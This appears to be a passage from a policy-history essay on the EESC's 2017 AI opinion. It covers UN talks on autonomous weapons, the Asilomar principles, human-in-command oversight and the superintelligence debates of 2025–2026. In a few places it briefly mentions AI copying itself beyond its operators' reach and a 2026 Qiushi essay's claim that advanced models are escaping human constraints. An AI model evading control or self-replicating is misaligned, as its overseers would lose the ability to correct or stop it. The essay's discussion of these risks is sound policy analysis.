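On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament passed its resolution by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Parliament urged the EU's governments to adopt a common position and work for negotiations on a binding international ban. It was more precise than the committee, because it insisted on human control over critical functions such as selecting and attacking targets, and it excluded systems that defend troops and civilians against fast threats such as missiles.

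The Parliament's drafters knew of the committee's opinion, since the preamble mentions it, but this does not prove that the opinion changed anything. The same preamble cites the two open letters, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Holy See, among others. The Parliament had already called for a ban in a February 2014 resolution on armed drones, more than three years before the committee did.

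The resolution was not binding, and the EU's main law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has a civilian use must follow the rules for that use. The lawmakers reasoned that defence is largely a matter for member states and that international law is the better framework for AI that uses lethal force. The committee had also looked to the UN for a ban. But this approach leaves Europeans dependent on talks in which any one country can block an agreement.

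### The UN talks in late 2026

In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for their seventh review conference, which is held about every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of the year, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of binding rules. The count is the campaign's own, but it fits other reports of a clear majority.

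*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting in detail. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and openly criticizes the outcome. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". A new sentence, reflecting the old argument that existing law suffices, suggested that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". During Friday night, the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included negotiations and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

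Countries at the UN talks agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028, and left its legal status unsettled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also took the more hopeful view. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

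The pessimists have the better case. Russia and the United States can each veto whatever the talks produce, and neither has shown any sign of wanting binding rules. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, so a ban could no longer be fully pre-emptive. Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as states did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Some of the largest military powers have not joined those treaties, and the same would probably be true of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

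After US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment that the White House announced in writing.

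Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would rule out a drone choosing its own targets. In another, the two sides agreed only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would permit the weapons the committee wanted to ban, because a general who orders an attack by a thousand drones and lets them decide whom to kill has been involved in launching it.

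## The opinion beside the Asilomar principles and other official texts

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, also organised the conference that produced the best-known AI principles of the period. AI researchers met specialists in economics, law, ethics and philosophy at Asilomar in California in January 2017, while the EESC was drafting its opinion. The conference lasted two and a half days and followed a two-day workshop for researchers the institute funded.

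The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the principles came about. The organisers collected views from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a list, and revised it after surveying the participants. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

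About nine in ten of the EESC members who voted also backed the opinion, but they voted once, on the whole text. At Asilomar every principle had to pass separately, which favoured wording that people with different views could accept. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on beneficial AI, so their agreement does not show what the whole field thought.

### Did the committee borrow from Asilomar?

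The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state in Principle 13 that applying AI to personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". In paragraph 3.15 of the opinion, the EESC wants to prevent AI applied to personal data from restricting people's real or perceived freedom. The idea of perceived liberty is unusual. It covers, for example, someone who stops writing freely because they suspect that an insurer's software is reading their messages, even if it is not. Two drafters could have thought of this separately, but they are less likely to have both put it in one sentence about AI and personal data.

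The committee left out "unreasonably", which makes its version stricter. Read literally, it would rule out even a justified restriction, such as police using AI to search a suspect's phone records under a warrant.

Paragraph 1.7 also resembles principle 11, under which AI should be compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". The committee listed all four and added integrity, privacy and gender diversity. Most of these are standard in European human rights texts, so the overlap alone proves little. But the committee also wanted systems to respect these values throughout their operation, a phrase that appears in principle 10.

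The committee could have borrowed from the Asilomar principles. The institute's page of principles is dated 11 August 2017, after the committee's vote, but the principles were public much earlier. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that took part, described them on 31 January, three months before the committee's section approved its draft.

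The opinion mentions Hawking, Human Rights Watch and OpenAI, but not Asilomar. Muller or an adviser probably had a copy of the principles, although both texts may have taken the phrase from an earlier source.

### Where the two texts differ

On present-day AI the two texts cover much of the same ground, but the committee was usually more specific.

| Subject | Asilomar principles | EESC opinion |
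|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI should be safe and secure throughout its working life, verifiably so where feasible (6) | Only systems that meet specific safety requirements should enter use (3.8) |
| Explanation | People should be able to find out why a system caused harm, and to audit AI used in court decisions (7, 8) | People should be able to understand and check AI decisions, including those on policing, mortgages and insurance (3.9–3.12) |
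| Responsibility | Designers and builders have a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of advanced AI (9) | Robots should not have legal personality, because producers might then escape liability (3.33) |
| Sharing the gains | AI should benefit as many people as possible (14, 15) | Researchers should study options such as an AI tax, a digital dividend and ownership shared between workers and employers (3.30–3.31) |
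| Democracy | Those who control advanced AI should respect and improve civic life (17) | Algorithms need transparency standards, partly because they can manipulate voters (3.38) |
| Competition | Developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (5) | Certified "responsible" AI could give the EU a competitive advantage (1.9) |

The opinion differs from the Asilomar principles partly because the principles were ideals that researchers from many countries could agree on, whereas the committee was advising institutions that make laws and fund research.

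The committee supported a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas Asilomar principle 18 is only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Neither position implies the other. Two countries could avoid an arms race by agreeing to keep a hundred autonomous drones each, and still use them. A ban on use alone, unlike a full ban, would let both build thousands.

The largest difference is over long-term risk, which Asilomar principles 19 to 23 cover under the separate heading "Longer-term Issues". The participants advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. They wanted planning for catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact", and strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself. They also wanted superintelligence to serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

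"Expected impact" means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction would have counted as 7.5 million expected deaths. By this measure, the extinction risk deserved 75 times as much effort as a disaster certain to kill 100,000 people. The result depends heavily on the probability. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 7,500, and the certain disaster would deserve far more effort.

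No one could measure that probability, so optimists and pessimists could each use their own estimate, which may be why the principle won such broad support. The principle is still a better way to set priorities than the committee's complaint about overshadowing, which included no estimate of the risk.

Principle 22 covers self-improving AI, the part of Hawking's argument that the committee left out. The Asilomar participants called for strict controls on such systems but did not say what those controls should be. The committee proposed watching for signs of general AI, a measure that does not appear in any of the 23 principles.

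Some people at Asilomar shared the committee's unease. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but disliked the hint in principle 19 that superhuman AI might be close. Weld thought it distracted from nearer problems such as job losses, and worried more about terrorists using AI than about AI turning on people by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, another signatory, preferred to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that, because little would be lost, in Yampolskiy's view, if the assumption proved wrong. That is true of modest preparations, such as safety research, but much less so of halting useful work.

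### Three official texts on AI beyond human ability

#### The White House, October 2016

The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* said general AI was at least decades away. White House officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should adopt almost the same near- to medium-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. In their view, work on present security, privacy and safety problems, along with some research on long-term risks, would build the ability to deal with larger problems later.

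This is a better argument than the committee's for concentrating on present-day AI, because it gives a reason. It supports measures that are useful whether or not the fears are justified, such as testing software before release, but not measures that make sense only if they are, such as a limit on how powerful an AI anyone may build. A government can put off deciding on such a limit if general AI is decades away, so the case for concentrating on present-day AI depends on the forecast.

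The officials also did some of the work that the committee later left undone in its plan to watch for "game-changers". They asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. The answers appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Researchers suggested three kinds of milestone:

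- one system handles broader and less structured tasks, for example a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person;
- one method replaces several that previously served different applications;
- researchers solve a specific technical problem, above all transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned to new kinds of task.

These milestones are still loosely defined, but people can check them more easily than the committee's "striking or significant" leaps. A single AI model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, which largely meets the second milestone. The officials also suggested repeating surveys of experts and running forecasting tournaments, so that governments could track how opinion changes.

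President Barack Obama made a similar point in a Wired interview that MIRI quotes. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general AI, and spoke of three to five decades during which later generations could see it coming and work out what to do. Many forecasters in 2026 would consider that timeline far too long.

The White House disagreed with the committee on weapons. Its officials credited autonomy with "safer, more humane military operations" but accepted that less human control carried risks. They wanted a government policy consistent with the laws of war and did not propose a ban.

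#### The European Parliament, February 2017

On 31 May 2016, exactly a year before the EESC's vote, the Luxembourgish MEP Mady Delvaux presented a much starker warning in the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). She wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this might threaten their control over their own creation and their ability "to ensure the survival of the species". She also mentioned the prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity", whereas the committee named no benefit of superintelligence.

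By January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) had dropped the earlier timescale of a few decades and the mention of a threat to human survival. It kept only the part of the warning that said AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

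Although Parliament described the danger more mildly in its final resolution, it asked for more work on it. Delvaux's draft had called for research with a way of checking results in the short term. The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities".

The resolution set out nearly the same principle as human-in-command more than three months before the committee adopted it. Members considered it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The kill switch also had a precedent. The law firm Dentons gave emergency kill switches as an example of how Parliament's code of conduct for researchers and designers would keep a human in final control of robots.

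#### The Council of Europe's assembly, April 2017

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, adopted *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* on 28 April 2017. The Assembly did not mention superintelligence, but it wanted guidelines under which every machine, robot and AI system would remain under human control and people could withdraw any power they had given these systems.

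Withdrawing an AI system's powers is more flexible than using a kill switch. A bank that distrusts its trading software could stop it from placing orders but still use its forecasts, whereas a kill switch would end both. But the bank can withdraw only the access it controls. If the software had copied itself to someone else's computers, cancelling its account at the bank would not stop the copy.

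The assembly was also clearer than the committee about responsibility. Its members wanted the creators, owners and managers of AI systems to answer for human rights violations even when no human had directly ordered the act. This would prevent a company or an army from blaming the machine, although courts would still have to divide responsibility among the people involved.

The assembly repeated its 2015 call for states to refrain from automated procedures that select individuals for killing or injury on the basis of mass surveillance data, and extended it from drones to other military equipment with AI. This is narrower than a ban on autonomous weapons, because it would not cover a machine that attacks any tank it detects. The assembly also included software that might damage databases, which touched on cyberwarfare a month before the committee raised its own concern about it.

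These clauses on responsibility and targeting came from the legal affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. In the committee's opinion of 26 April 2017, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, the rapporteur, Latvian parliamentarian Boriss Cilevičs, admitted that the committee's members lacked the expertise to give a legal view of technologies that might sound like science fiction.

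### How early was the opinion?

The EESC adopted its opinion almost a year before the European Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018. The opinion was early in treating AI as a subject for the whole of society and in covering jobs, privacy, elections, war and superintelligence in one text. Its points about long-term risk and human control were not new. Delvaux, the White House and the Asilomar participants had already discussed AI that exceeds human ability, and Parliament had asked for human control at all times.

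Charlotte Stix (2021), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave the opinion more credit in a survey of EU policy on AI. Stix called it, "in a way", one of the "inflection points" in the EU's view of itself as a leader in ethical AI, partly because of its human-in-command approach, its support for AI that benefits society and its practical next steps. Stix mentioned the ban on autonomous weapons and the dangers of superintelligence only briefly, and said the committee had also discussed superintelligence only briefly.

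The opinion was the earliest of the three main documents that Stix used to describe the EU's vision. The others were a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, and the December 2018 draft guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI. Parliament's robotics resolution was not one of the three, but it already included a charter of ethics for robotics and a demand for constant human control, so it is at least as plausible a turning point as the opinion.

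The later documents resemble the opinion, but that does not prove they drew on it. According to EU Reporter, when the Commission announced the expert group in March 2018, Muller said the announcement fully accepted the committee's requests, which included a pan-European ethical code for AI. Muller then joined the group and could bring the committee's ideas directly into its work.

### What happened to human-in-command

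In January 2019 the European Economic and Social Committee summarised its views in a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The paper repeated the human-in-command principle almost word for word and again opposed legal personality for robots. It also revisited work, education, privacy and European infrastructure, but left out autonomous weapons, superintelligence and the plan to watch for game-changers.

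The paper was short, and the committee may have preferred subjects on which the EU could legislate. The omission is still significant, because human-in-command had been the committee's whole answer to superintelligence in 2017, and less than two years later it used the principle without mentioning superintelligence.

The Commission's expert group defined the principle more precisely in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which distinguished three forms of human oversight. If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, for example, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, employees help design the system and monitor how it works. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all, or to keep the ability to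 override its decisions.

This is close to Muller's own explanation and more practical than controlling every machine at all times. A bank's managers, for example, can decide whether to automate lending without checking each loan.

The experts still covered the committee's two most distant subjects to some extent. They listed autonomous weapons among their critical concerns and supported Parliament's 2018 resolution on these weapons. They mentioned superintelligence in a footnote, as something some people considered a long-term concern and many others thought unrealistic.

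### Superintelligence in the debate of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have signed. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The institute's position had become much stricter since Asilomar. Principle 23 allowed a company to decide for itself to go ahead if it believed it was serving humanity, whereas the Statement would require it to wait until scientists and the public agreed. The Statement also extends Muller's idea of human choice from using AI to building it. It does not specify how anyone would measure a consensus or enforce the prohibition.

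Governments now use the word "superintelligence" much more readily too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI. The EESC had complained that superintelligence drew attention away from ordinary AI. The US government's use of one name for both makes it harder to tell whether an official text concerns a customer service chatbot or a machine that could outthink humans.

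An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, came closer to Hawking's warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) described signs that the most advanced models were already escaping human constraints. It warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The White House had described that scenario ten years earlier as a long-standing subject of science fiction.
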